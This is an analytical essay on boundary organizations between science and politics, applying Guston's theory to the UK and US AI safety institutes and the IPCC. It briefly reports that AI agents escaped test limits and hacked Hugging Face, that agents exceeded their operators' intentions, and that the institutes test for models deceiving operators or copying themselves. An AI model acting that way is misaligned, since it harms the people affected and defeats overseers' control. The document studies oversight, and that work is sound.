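# Boundary organizations between science and politics: AI Safety Institutes and IPCC-style AI panels

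## What a boundary organization is and how it is supposed to work

A boundary organization is a body that works between science and politics, involves people from both, and answers to both. The political scientist David Guston developed the idea in the late 1990s from studies of American science policy, and other scholars soon applied it to environmental bodies. The most prominent climate body working between science and politics is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research for governments. AI now has two rough counterparts. State institutes, which began as the UK and US AI Safety Institutes, test advanced models. Expert panels, those behind the International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI, summarise research for governments.

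Such bodies exist because governments need knowledge they cannot produce themselves, and because each side has reason to be wary of the other. Scientists worry that politicians will distort the findings, while politicians and voters worry that experts will settle a political question and present the answer as science. Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, calls these dangers the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics. He is concerned about one side copying the other's norms and habits without thinking, but he does not assume that science was free of values beforehand or politics free of reason.

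### Boundary work and the things that steady it

Sociologists of science doubt that anyone can cleanly separate science from politics, with facts on one side and decisions on the other, because they find no fixed property that sets science apart from everything else. Instead, they find people arguing over where the line goes, an activity the sociologist Thomas Gieryn named boundary work. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, gives an example from Sheila Jasanoff's research on the scientific committees that advise US regulators. Making policy was harder when committee members insisted on a sharp division between the scientific and policy parts of their task, and easier when they deliberately blurred it.

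That leaves open how much blurring is good. Jasanoff's cases varied and give no general rule, so scholars looked for things that might stabilize the boundary between science and politics. One is the boundary object, which people on both sides can use for their own purposes without agreeing on what it is for. For example, a scientist can use a patent to establish who made a discovery first, and a politician can count it as evidence that research money produces results.

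A standardized package goes further and changes what people do on both sides. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds and conducts medical research, at first negotiated each cooperative agreement with a private firm separately. Over time, its technology transfer office wrote a model agreement as a starting point for new projects, and such a model can lead both parties to cooperate more often. The distinction between objects and packages is loose in practice (Guston uses patents as an example of both), and both share the weakness that they work only while everyone consents. If researchers lose interest in patents, or politicians stop treating them as a measure of anything, patents no longer stabilize the boundary between science and politics.

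### Guston's three criteria

Guston's answer was to look for an organization that could keep such arrangements going. His plainest statement of it comes from a meeting at Rutgers University in December 1999, which Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, wrote up. A boundary organization meets three criteria:

1. It gives people the opportunity, and sometimes the incentive, to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages.
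2. It involves people from both sides, along with professionals who often mediate between them.
3. It stands at the frontier of science and politics and has a distinct line of accountability to each.

The third criterion, accountability to both sides, matters most. A committee of a dozen professors fails it if they report only to the minister who appointed them. David Cash's study of American agricultural extension, which brings university research to farmers, gives an example of accountability to both sides. A county extension agent works for a university, but an elected county committee helps set the agent's priorities and can recommend that the university hire or fire an agent. The agent therefore has to satisfy farmers as well as scientists.

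### Delegation, and why two principals

The third criterion borrows from principal-agent theory, which economists and political scientists use to describe what happens when one party, the principal, hands a task it cannot do to another party, the agent, that can. The agent takes the job for its own reasons. When a legislature pays for research, the legislature is the principal and the scientists are its agents.

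The agent knows more about the work than the principal does. Guston finds this point as early as 1884, when the geologist John Wesley Powell told a congressional commission that the law could not directly control scientific work because researchers had to keep modifying it. This gap in knowledge creates two problems, both with names from insurance. Before the bargain, the principal cannot easily tell which agent is the right one, a problem called hidden information or adverse selection. In health insurance, for example, the people most eager to buy tend to be those who will need it. After the bargain, the principal cannot easily see what the agent is doing, a problem called hidden behaviour or moral hazard. Fire insurance, for example, gives an owner a motive for arson. In research, hidden behaviour can mean fraud or the old practice of saving money from one grant to spend on a more interesting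 project.

Insurers respond with monitoring and incentives, such as sending investigators to suspicious fires and giving credits to customers who install sprinklers. For decades after the Second World War, the US government did little of either with its scientists. *Retiring the Social Contract for Science*, Guston's 2000 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a policy that trusted self-regulation to keep research honest and basic research to turn into useful products more or less by itself. Misconduct cases and a weak economy eroded that trust from the late 1970s. NIH eventually had one office that provided monitoring by overseeing misconduct investigations. Another provided an incentive by helping NIH scientists patent and license their inventions, since the inventors shared in the royalties.

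*Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (Guston 1999) uses the case of the technology transfer office to set out the concept of a boundary organization. Lawyers and licensing experts worked there alongside scientists. The patents gave Congress a measure of productivity and gave researchers money and connections. Guston argues that the office kept the boundary between politics and science stable by serving successfully as the agent of both Congress and the researchers.

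A body with only one principal either does what that principal wants or exploits what the principal cannot see. With two, each side depends on the body for something. Politicians want evidence that research serves public goals, while scientists want support and some protection from meddling. If the body leans too far towards one side, it risks losing the other's support and then has less to offer the side it leaned towards. Guston and colleagues call the arrangement "almost Madisonian", after the American founder who wanted rival interests to check each other. The quarrel over what counts as science continues inside the organization as part of its daily work, while the boundary looks settled from outside. Earlier sociologists had explained how organizations protect themselves by keeping outside authorities at a distance, whereas Guston attributes the stability to answering to opposed authorities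 at once.

Guston lets the principals judge whether the body succeeds, and then takes its success as a sign that the boundary is stable. By that measure, a body that pleased both sides could count as successful for years even if nobody used its findings to decide anything.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, mainly because members wanted technical advice independent of the executive branch, according to *New Challenge or the Past Revisited* (Kunkle, 1995). Its governing board had six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties (OTA, *Annual Report to the Congress*, 1996). Congressional committees requested the studies, and the OTA delivered each finished report to Congress and the public at the same time. It produced nearly 800 reports, according to *Can the Office of Technology Assessment Be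 Privatized* in *The Scientist*.

Other policy-analysis bodies became partisan over time, and scholars wondered why OTA had not. Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* ties experts' strategies to the structure of the institution they serve, and tests this theory on OTA. Guston and colleagues give a similar explanation, that neutrality was OTA's best strategy because it had to satisfy Democrats and Republicans both on its board and among the committees that read its work. Staff negotiated the partisan differences afresh for each study and produced reports that either party could use.

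The new Republican majority still abolished the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Guston attributes this mainly to fiscal discipline. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* gives a similar motive, that cutting one of its own offices gave Congress the moral authority to cut deeper elsewhere. Kunkle adds that opponents revived a worry from the office's founding that it would duplicate the work of other agencies.

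None of these reasons was that OTA was biased. OTA is therefore decent evidence that answering to two principals can keep an analyst neutral, but poor evidence that the arrangement can help it survive. Neutrality may even have made the office more vulnerable, because no party had a strong reason to fight for an office whose reports helped everyone a little. OTA is also an awkward example of a boundary organization, because both of its principals were political. Guston says only that the logic is akin to that of a boundary organization, and his account includes no scientific principal to whom the office had to answer.

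### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), which funds and reviews research on air pollution, grew out of a dispute between the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the car industry. In 1977 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA to ban any new vehicle or part it found to threaten public health, and to require manufacturers to prove that their products posed no such threat. This placed a heavy burden on the companies and did little to help the EPA, which distrusted the industry's research. In the presentation *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence*, HEI's then president, Greenbaum (2022), calls the result "dueling, defensive science". Charles Powers, an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, an EPA official, persuaded the heads of the car companies to try a joint institute, which opened in 1980.

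Each side paid about $3 million a year. Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor, chaired the first board, which included the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs. The sponsors approve the board's members and say what they need to know, but they have little further control over the research. The board appoints, without consulting them, a research committee that selects studies by competition and a separate review committee that criticises the finished work. HEI publishes that critique with the study, whatever the results. It also manages its own agents closely, through regular quality audits and contracts that let it shape the work. It takes no policy positions because, as Greenbaum explains, the board feared that people would read later findings as support for a position already taken.

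*Air Quality Standards* (1986), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that both EPA and industry officials considered HEI's research credible, objective and of high quality. The EPA rated at least 44 percent of the research as highly relevant to current regulatory and policy questions, which could be seen as either a high or a low share. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed HEI and found its work to be of high quality but not relevant or timely enough. The Academy advised HEI to work more closely with its sponsors, seek money outside the car industry, and relax its insistence on balanced funding. The last recommendation poses a difficulty for a theory in which that balance keeps the organization stable. Partly in response to the review, HEI broadened its board, mission and sponsorship.

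The Health Effects Institute is still running. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2025) shows that in the year to June 2025, EPA grants for its air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million, while industry contributions stayed near $5.3 million. But the EPA also paid $5.1 million under separate contracts for energy research. In September 2025 the agency awarded a further $15 million over five years, according to the grants database HigherGov. That is about $3 million a year, the same nominal sum as at the start.

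HEI has outlived OTA by three decades, plausibly because it has two funders. Congress alone could close OTA, whereas the EPA or the car industry could hurt HEI badly but not close it alone. HEI again fits Guston's definition imperfectly, since its two funders are a regulator and the firms it regulates, and science enters through the board and the committees. Looking back at the 1999 workshop, Powers thought it right to ask "to what?" and "to whom?" such bodies are boundary organizations. Environmental groups, local communities and the car workers' union also had a stake, he said, and HEI took a long time to learn this.

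### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The Academy found that HEI produced good science that arrived late or missed the question, which is a common verdict. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, offer terms for describing this problem. Information is salient if it bears on a choice that someone has to make and reaches them in time. It is credible if it meets standards of scientific plausibility and technical adequacy. It is legitimate if the process that produced it was unbiased and fair, and took account of the values and circumstances of those affected.

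Each audience judges all three for itself, so different audiences can disagree about the same document. A state government may trust a survey of an aquifer because the state's best geologists wrote it and their peers reviewed it, while a farmer above the aquifer may dismiss it because the geologists do not know the local conditions.

Cash and colleagues argue that each test has a threshold, and that an effort can fail if it falls below any one of them. Their example of missing salience is the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review. Its main intended readers, the governments in the biodiversity convention, had little interest in the questions it addressed and largely ignored it.

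The tests are hard to pass together because meeting one can make another harder to meet. Bringing officials in to frame the questions makes the answers more relevant, but it can also make the science look political. Keeping officials out protects credibility but makes the work less relevant to the decision. Inviting more groups makes the process fairer, but it may shift the question until it no longer interests the people who have to act. HEI looks like an example of the second trade-off. It kept its sponsors out of the choice of studies, and a complaint about relevance followed. The 1993 review advised HEI to improve relations with its sponsors, which suggests that keeping them out led to the complaint but does not prove it.

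The effects can also run in the same direction. Cash and colleagues found that in southwest Nebraska, a local water district and the county extension agent brought farmers, state managers and scientists together to build computer models of the aquifer. Farmers and managers set the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do. Federal geologists supplied the modelling and peer review, and district technicians collected data from local wells. The local data made the models more believable, and local people had a hand in building them. By the late 1990s, several Texas districts wanted to regulate pumping, but they had no such brokers and lacked the models they needed to persuade their constituents. The comparison suggests that brokers help, though the districts surely differed in other ways too. Cash and colleagues admit that they have no formula for striking the balance.

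### How far anyone has tested the theory

The hypothesis is that boundary organizations help usable knowledge pass between science and policy. The 1999 workshop was meant to find out whether any organizations fitted the criteria and to gather experience of how they worked, not to test the hypothesis. Guston and colleagues call it a "plausibility probe". The participants looked at five candidates, including HEI and agricultural extension. William Clark of Harvard, who closed the meeting, called himself skeptical but very enthusiastic. He warned that the word "organization" draws attention to structure when much of the success seemed to come from process, and he asked whether even the successful ones change users' decisions at all.

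*In Order to Aid in Diffusing Useful and Practical Information* (Cash 2001) presents what Cash calls a preliminary test, using research on the High Plains aquifer that included interviews with more than 80 scientists, managers, agents and farmers and a survey of 220 extension agents. He found that extension bodies help mediate between science and policy at local, state and national level. This is real support, but the users were farmers who mostly wanted the information. It is weaker evidence about bodies whose users are fighting over what the information implies.

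The evidence was still thin nine years later, when *Toward a General Theory of Boundary Work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010), which Guston co-wrote, noted that most of it came from single cases in a few countries in Europe and North America. The paper compared natural resource programmes in developing countries and found six kinds of boundary work, each needing its own way of organizing. In its scheme, advising one decision maker differs from writing an assessment for several parties who are bargaining with each other. An institute that tests AI models for its own government is closer to the first, and a panel that reports to many governments is closer to the second, so a design that suits one may not suit the other.

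The sharper doubts concern international politics. Clark Miller raised some at the 1999 workshop, drawing on a study of the body that advises the UN climate convention on science and technology. Its members are government representatives with relevant expertise. Their official role is to give advice, but in practice they behaved more like a legislative subcommittee: they asked others for expert advice, judged its value, and occasionally set up new advisory arrangements. Miller concluded that the theory treats science and politics as two fairly uniform domains, when institutions within each can differ greatly. He also thought it understates the power of bodies between them, since this one could shape both the knowledge and the decisions.

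*Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making* criticizes the boundary metaphor from within international relations, the academic study of politics between states. It finds a mismatch between how scientists, policy makers and stakeholders actually interact and the international organizations to which scholars apply the metaphor. It also argues that "coproduction", the idea that knowledge and social order take shape together, rests on weak assumptions, and that politicized science is the more likely of the two dangers in world politics.

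That objection is serious because Guston's balance needs two principals of comparable power. An international panel has many governments on its political side, often with opposed interests. Clark told the 1999 workshop that governments in the ozone negotiations presumed scientific information to be tainted by the interests of whichever country produced it. The scientists have no comparable power to withhold money or block a text. They can refuse to take part or say publicly that the result misstates the evidence, but whether that is enough to balance the governments' power will depend on the rules of the particular body.

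## Government institutes that test AI models: the UK and the US

A national institute that tests AI models serves one government, so it avoids some of the difficulties of an international panel. It does have difficulty getting access to models. A car safety agency can buy a car and crash it, but nobody outside an AI company can test a model before release unless the company agrees.

### How the UK institute gets a model and what it tests

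The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 by turning a temporary taskforce into a permanent research body inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The department's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) describes the mission as minimising surprise from rapid advances in AI. The leading companies had already pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems, and the department said it would seek the same for the institute, though it had no legal power to require it. The department also planned for companies to lend staff to the institute, which would keep its knowledge current but bring in people with ties to the firms it tests.

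The department expected early tests to cover four areas. Testers would check whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime or acquire a weapon, and whether it caused social harms such as bias and manipulation. They would try to break the safeguards that companies put on their models. They would check whether a model could do things that might lead to a loss of control, such as deceiving its human operators or copying itself. Companies already ran many of their own tests, but the department objected that these tests followed no common standard and that outsiders could not verify the results. It added that some national security tests need very sensitive knowledge that only governments have.

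In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The government, as political principal, had narrowed the task of the institute, its agent, since the 2023 list included biased outputs. The institute's main job is still to test new types of model before and after release, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

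AISI shares its results with ministers, regulators, companies, other governments and the public, but only "as appropriate", so the public may not see all of them. It does not certify models as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. If a test finds a problem, the company can fix it, delay the model or release it anyway.

### How one finding reached Parliament

AISI researchers measure a model's hacking ability by its "cyber time horizon". They estimate how long each of a set of hacking tasks would take a human expert, and find the task length at which the model still succeeds at a chosen rate. For example, a model with an 80 percent time horizon of one hour succeeds four times in five on tasks that would take an expert an hour. The researchers then fit an exponential curve to the results of the most capable models at each date.

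In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the 80 percent horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in late 2024. Its estimate in November 2025 had been eight months. The newer rate means almost sixfold growth in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate. AISI based the newer estimate on a narrow set of tasks and limited how much text the models could process. It called the curve an imperfect model and not a prediction. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had already done much better than the curve, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

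AISI published this work in May, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, cited it to Parliament on 7 September in a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026, HCWS314). He told MPs that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. This summary is fair, since it rounds the figure only slightly, in the cautious direction, and keeps the point about newer models. However, it does not mention that the set of tasks was narrow or repeat the warning about prediction, and few readers would guess that "reliably" allowed one failure in five.

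The doubling time is a boundary object. Researchers can use it to compare models and a minister can use it to explain spending, without the two agreeing on what the government should do. Showing that it changed a decision is harder. In the same statement, Narayan listed £115 million for AI biosecurity and for a team to respond to incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. But that money was part of a wider defence investment plan, and a summer of incidents in which agents had gone beyond what their operators intended prompted the statement. The finding supported a case for action that ministers already had other reasons to make.

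One of those incidents happened at AISI, during testing in which staff had deliberately given agents internet access. AISI stopped the work, investigated and published the results, and it is now tightening the security of its test environments. Testing dangerous abilities carries some risk, and in this case AISI was investigating its own work.

### The pressures of late 2026

The Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding regulation for the few companies that build the most powerful models. By October 2026, as Rough notes, the government had introduced no such law. This became harder to defend after that summer's incidents, in which OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incidents and asked whether voluntary commitments were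 still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Parliament's human rights committee went further and called for a new oversight body with enforcement powers (Woollacott, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, 2026).

Narayan (2026) said in a letter to the chair of the Commons business committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister promised to legislate wherever necessary and praised AISI's more than one hundred technical experts. He compared the moment to 1833, when Britain created its first factory inspectors because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. AISI, by contrast, has experts but no law for them to enforce.

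The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, lists ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, the second of which is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The MPs call AISI's work "invaluable" and say voluntary cooperation has made it possible. But they say such cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The list also includes the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

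Eleven days later AISI's directors wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) said that companies were using AI to build their next models, which appeared to be speeding up development. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

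Burnham read parts of the letter to a committee of MPs the next day, and the government published it that afternoon. The transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) shows Burnham setting out four principles: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also describes a new Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement while Britain leads the G20 in 2027. The letter was salient because it reached someone with a decision to make, and he used it within a day. It was not the only influence on Burnham, who said his position also came from talks with the AI companies and with other leaders.

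None of this gave AISI a right to see a model. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. Independent checking is one of his principles for negotiation, but AISI does not yet have the legal power to do it.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asks whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow. One option is to make it a regulator, since it already has the expertise and a separate regulator would have to compete with it for the same few specialists. But a company may show a research body things that it would pass to a regulator only through its lawyers. A body that could block releases would also have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the business committee wants that decision to be made by a government accountable to Parliament.

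The committee lists the two powers as different gaps, and they can be separated. Parliament could require companies to give AISI their models for testing and leave the power to halt a release with a minister or another body. The Health Effects Institute and the EPA divide their work in a similar way, with the EPA keeping the power to regulate. This seems the better option, because AISI would no longer depend on companies' goodwill and would not have to judge its own evidence. The requirement would still reduce that goodwill somewhat, and it would be hard to enforce against companies based in the United States or China.

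### The American institute

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute under President Biden, at about the same time as Britain created its own. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate. As in Britain, access to models was voluntary. In August 2024 NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI.

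*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes the centre as being in a poor state by November 2026. Its director was hired in April and fired within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

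The same story reports that the administration recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. This comes from two anonymous former officials, so it is less certain than the vacancy or the halt to publication. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said in a statement that Trump had set up a "Super Intelligence Force" and asked his council of science advisers for a report on risks. Some people welcome the new reporting line because it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials will politicize its findings or soften them to please the industry.

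The US government also keeps the rules for testing secret. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what companies have agreed to hand over or who reads the results.

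It is also unclear how voluntary the framework is. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. An analysis in Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice. The US government has shown that it can stop a release, which the British government cannot do, but its testing body has become less visible.

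### Whom the institutes answer to

No published study appears to have applied Guston's three criteria for a boundary organization to these institutes. The comparison here uses his criteria, but the conclusions are not his.

AISI meets the first criterion because it produces things that both sides can use, such as the doubling time. The technical standards it is now drafting for international discussion could become a standardized package if companies and governments both adopt them. AISI also meets the second criterion, since scientists and civil servants work there together. CAISI is harder to judge. An unpublished test can still be useful to officials and the company concerned, but outside scientists cannot use it.

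Both bodies have trouble with the third criterion, a distinct line of accountability to each side. AISI's line of accountability to politicians is clear and has become shorter. Burnham abolished the science department in July 2026 and moved AISI into the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) places it under the new unit that serves the Prime Minister. Until the end of September, Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). MPs can also question AISI. At a hearing in October, its staff gave evidence after four companies explained how they work with it (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons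 Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

A scientific principal is much harder to find. AISI began with an external advisory board, but advising AISI did not make the board its principal. Scientists have some influence, because other researchers can criticise what AISI publishes and its own scientists can resign, but no scientific body set AISI its task or can hold it to account. On a strict reading, AISI is a government research body with good scientific practices, and it fails Guston's third criterion.

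CAISI started out somewhat closer to meeting it, because NIST has its own standing among scientists and engineers. But NIST is part of the Commerce Department, and an informal channel to the White House would weaken whatever protection NIST offers. The halt to publication matters even more, because publication is the main way scientists can judge an institute's work when they have no formal control over it.

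The companies may be the more important second party. They did not create the institutes, so they are not principals in the ordinary sense. But they do benefit from the institutes' work, including tests that draw on government secrets and the ability to say that a government has examined their model. They can also punish an institute by withholding their next model, and the ability to punish is a large part of a principal's power.

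The Health Effects Institute also depended on the industry it studied, but the carmakers could not stop it publishing, and the law already required them to prove their products safe. British law puts no such burden on AI companies. Unlike the carmakers, they do not fund the institute or approve its board, but any of them could legally end AISI's early access to its models. Calling the companies a third principal stretches the theory but describes the incentives well. If anything balances ministers' power over AISI, it is the companies' power, since scientists have far less than either.

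### The capture objection

Capture happens when a public body comes to serve the industry it is supposed to watch. An institute that needs access to a company's next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over its current one. Without falsifying anything, it could choose gentler tests, describe a result more softly or agree to leave out a detail. Byrne raised a related case with Burnham, saying that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham did not address the redactions in his reply, but said he had been speaking directly to the leading companies, including Anthropic.

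People also move between government and the companies. Onwurah wrote in her letter that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, had a clear conflict of interest because he had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. This is not evidence against AISI, which is a separate body, but AISI recruits from the same small group of people.

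One argument for cooperating with AI companies is that it gives an institute access that no outside body has. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a test on AISI's hardest simulated computer network, one of a series built in consultation with the government's cyber security centre. The network has no deliberately planted weakness. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which showed what they could do if someone got past those safeguards. An outsider using the public version could not have measured this.

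This is a strong reply on access but a weaker one on independence. A high score on a hacking test is a warning to a government but also good publicity for the model, so a company has little reason to suppress it. The directors' letter to Burnham is better evidence of independence, because companies that want to release models quickly would not welcome a warning that safety methods may not keep up. But some of those companies had been telling Burnham that they were worried too. The best evidence would be a finding that AISI published despite a company's attempt to block it. If AISI gave way, that would probably never become public.

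A legal right of access would give companies less power over AISI, since they could no longer punish it by withholding a model. It would not reduce pressure from ministers, who fund AISI and now have it at the centre of government. The American centre is an example of how easily publication can stop when no rule requires it. A duty to publish test results by a fixed date, except for details that would help an attacker, would give outside scientists results to check, whether the pressure came from companies or ministers.

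## How the IPCC joins scientists and governments, and where it strains

The IPCC brings together nearly every government in the world and hundreds of volunteer researchers, under written rules on what each group may do to the text of its reports. The UK institute answers to a single government and has no scientific body of comparable weight.

The United States had a large part in this design. According to De Pryck's history of the panel, scientists in the late 1980s thought the evidence already justified a climate treaty. The US government feared the cost of regulating emissions and wanted countries to agree on the facts first. It accepted an expert panel but insisted that member states govern it. Two UN bodies founded the IPCC in 1988, and any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization can take part.

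The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and ways of cutting emissions. Each writes its own report under an elected bureau with two co-chairs, and a synthesis report then draws on all three.

### One assessment from outline to approval

Under the IPCC's procedures (2013), the bureau first invites experts to a scoping meeting, where they draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to commission the report and agree on its scope, outline, schedule and budget. They decide by consensus, so a few governments can hold up any of these decisions.

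Governments and observer organizations nominate authors, but the bureau selects them. It has to balance scientific views, regions, gender and experience, and it can add experts whose publications it knows. A government therefore cannot keep its scientists out by refusing to nominate them. The US government nominated nobody for the current assessment, yet 55 people at US institutions are authors, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the US withdrawal. Hicks and Ward count 209 lead authors and more than 600 contributing authors for the 2013 physical science report.

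IPCC authors do no new research for the report. They assess published studies and describe competing views that have real scientific support. They use standard terms to show how strong the evidence for a finding is and how far experts agree.

Outside experts review the first draft, normally for eight weeks. Governments and experts review the second draft, and each government sends one combined set of comments. Two to four review editors per chapter check that the authors consider every substantive comment and, as the InterAcademy Partnership (2025) explains, that the text reflects genuine controversies. Governments can object at this stage, but the authors decide what the chapters say. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies, so anyone can see what a government asked for.

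Governments have much more power over the Summary for Policymakers, which condenses thousands of pages into about thirty. The co-chairs draft it, governments comment in writing, and their delegates then meet to approve it line by line. Bremer and Wagner (2025), in *A Model at its Limits*, interviewed nine IPCC contributors, who described frequent disputes in these sessions, particularly over carbon dioxide and fossil fuels. The summary must be consistent with the chapters, so authors can refuse a sentence that contradicts them or has no basis in them. This rule works better against false insertions than against deletions, which governments request more often, because a summary has to leave most things out anyway.

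Governments "accept" the chapters, agreeing that they are comprehensive, objective and balanced, without negotiating each line as they do in the summary. After that, apart from minor editing, authors may change a chapter only to make it consistent with the summary. Negotiated wording can therefore enter the scientific text, but the authors must list the changes.

### Relevant to policy without prescribing it

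IPCC reports must be relevant to policy but "neutral with respect to policy", in the words of the rulebook (quoted in Keating, 2026, *Q&A*). Authors can say what is likely to follow from a choice but not which choice to make. For example, scientists can calculate the carbon budget for any temperature limit, meaning how much carbon dioxide people can still emit without exceeding it, but governments choose the limit.

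Most of the contributors Bremer and Wagner interviewed thought the rule against prescribing policy made the IPCC more legitimate, but they also found it constraining. In the IPCC's early years, a scientist could believe that good evidence would lead to action more or less by itself. After three decades in which it mostly has not, some contributors want permission to say what governments should do.

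### The 1.5°C target as a boundary object

The temperature targets grew partly out of a tool for comparing climate models. Modellers doubled the carbon dioxide in each model and called the resulting warming climate sensitivity. Lahn, in *Boundary Objects*, describes how early assessments summarised the results as a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C, which the IPCC's chair presented to the climate convention's first conference in 1995. Negotiators now had a simple way to discuss the whole climate system in degrees of warming.

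The 1992 climate convention committed countries to avoid "dangerous" interference with the climate without defining "dangerous", so governments still had to settle what it meant. The European Union adopted a limit of 2°C in 1996, and the parties to the convention did the same in 2010. The EU believed the limit came from science, while most of the scientific literature treats it as a political choice. The IPCC never endorsed any limit, but it increasingly organized its findings by degrees of warming, which helped both views persist. Developing countries and activists who thought 2°C unsafe asked for a lower temperature limit rather than a different kind of target, and the 2015 Paris Agreement included 1.5°C as a further ambition.

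Negotiators used the 1.5°C limit to settle an argument, at least for a while, but researchers had published few studies on how to stay within it. Governments asked the IPCC to compare the effects of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming and to describe ways of staying within each limit. In a chapter of De Pryck and Hulme's *Part V* (2022), Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist argue that the resulting 2018 report put heavy strain on the rule against prescribing policy. Many of the report's pathways relied on growing crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide, which nobody had tested on a large scale. The IPCC did not recommend this method, but readers could easily take its inclusion as a recommendation.

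The "Bali Box" was a less durable boundary object. In 2007 the IPCC published a box of figures on how far developed countries as a group would have to cut emissions to limit warming to 2°C, and negotiators with different interests used it to discuss how to share the effort. The scientists behind the figures later calculated what developing countries would also have to do. Critics then attacked the numbers as unfair, and the box lost its authority, which had depended on its judgement about fairness staying implicit.

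### SBSTA and Miller's alternative

The Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice (SBSTA), the climate convention's advisory body, sits between the IPCC and the full climate negotiations. It considers IPCC reports, negotiates what the convention should say about them, and can ask the IPCC for further technical papers. This gives IPCC advice official standing in the negotiations, but government delegates grant that standing. In December 2018, Saudi Arabia, the United States, Russia and Kuwait refused to let SBSTA "welcome" the IPCC's 1.5°C report and would only agree to "note" it. The session ended without an agreed text on the report.

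Clark Miller had studied SBSTA when he questioned Guston's theory at the 1999 workshop. In 2001 he proposed "hybrid management" as a better description of what such bodies do. A hybrid, in his sense, mixes scientific and political elements so closely that no one can separate them in practice. Managing hybrids means putting these mixtures together, taking them apart, drawing boundaries where needed, and coordinating work in several places at once.

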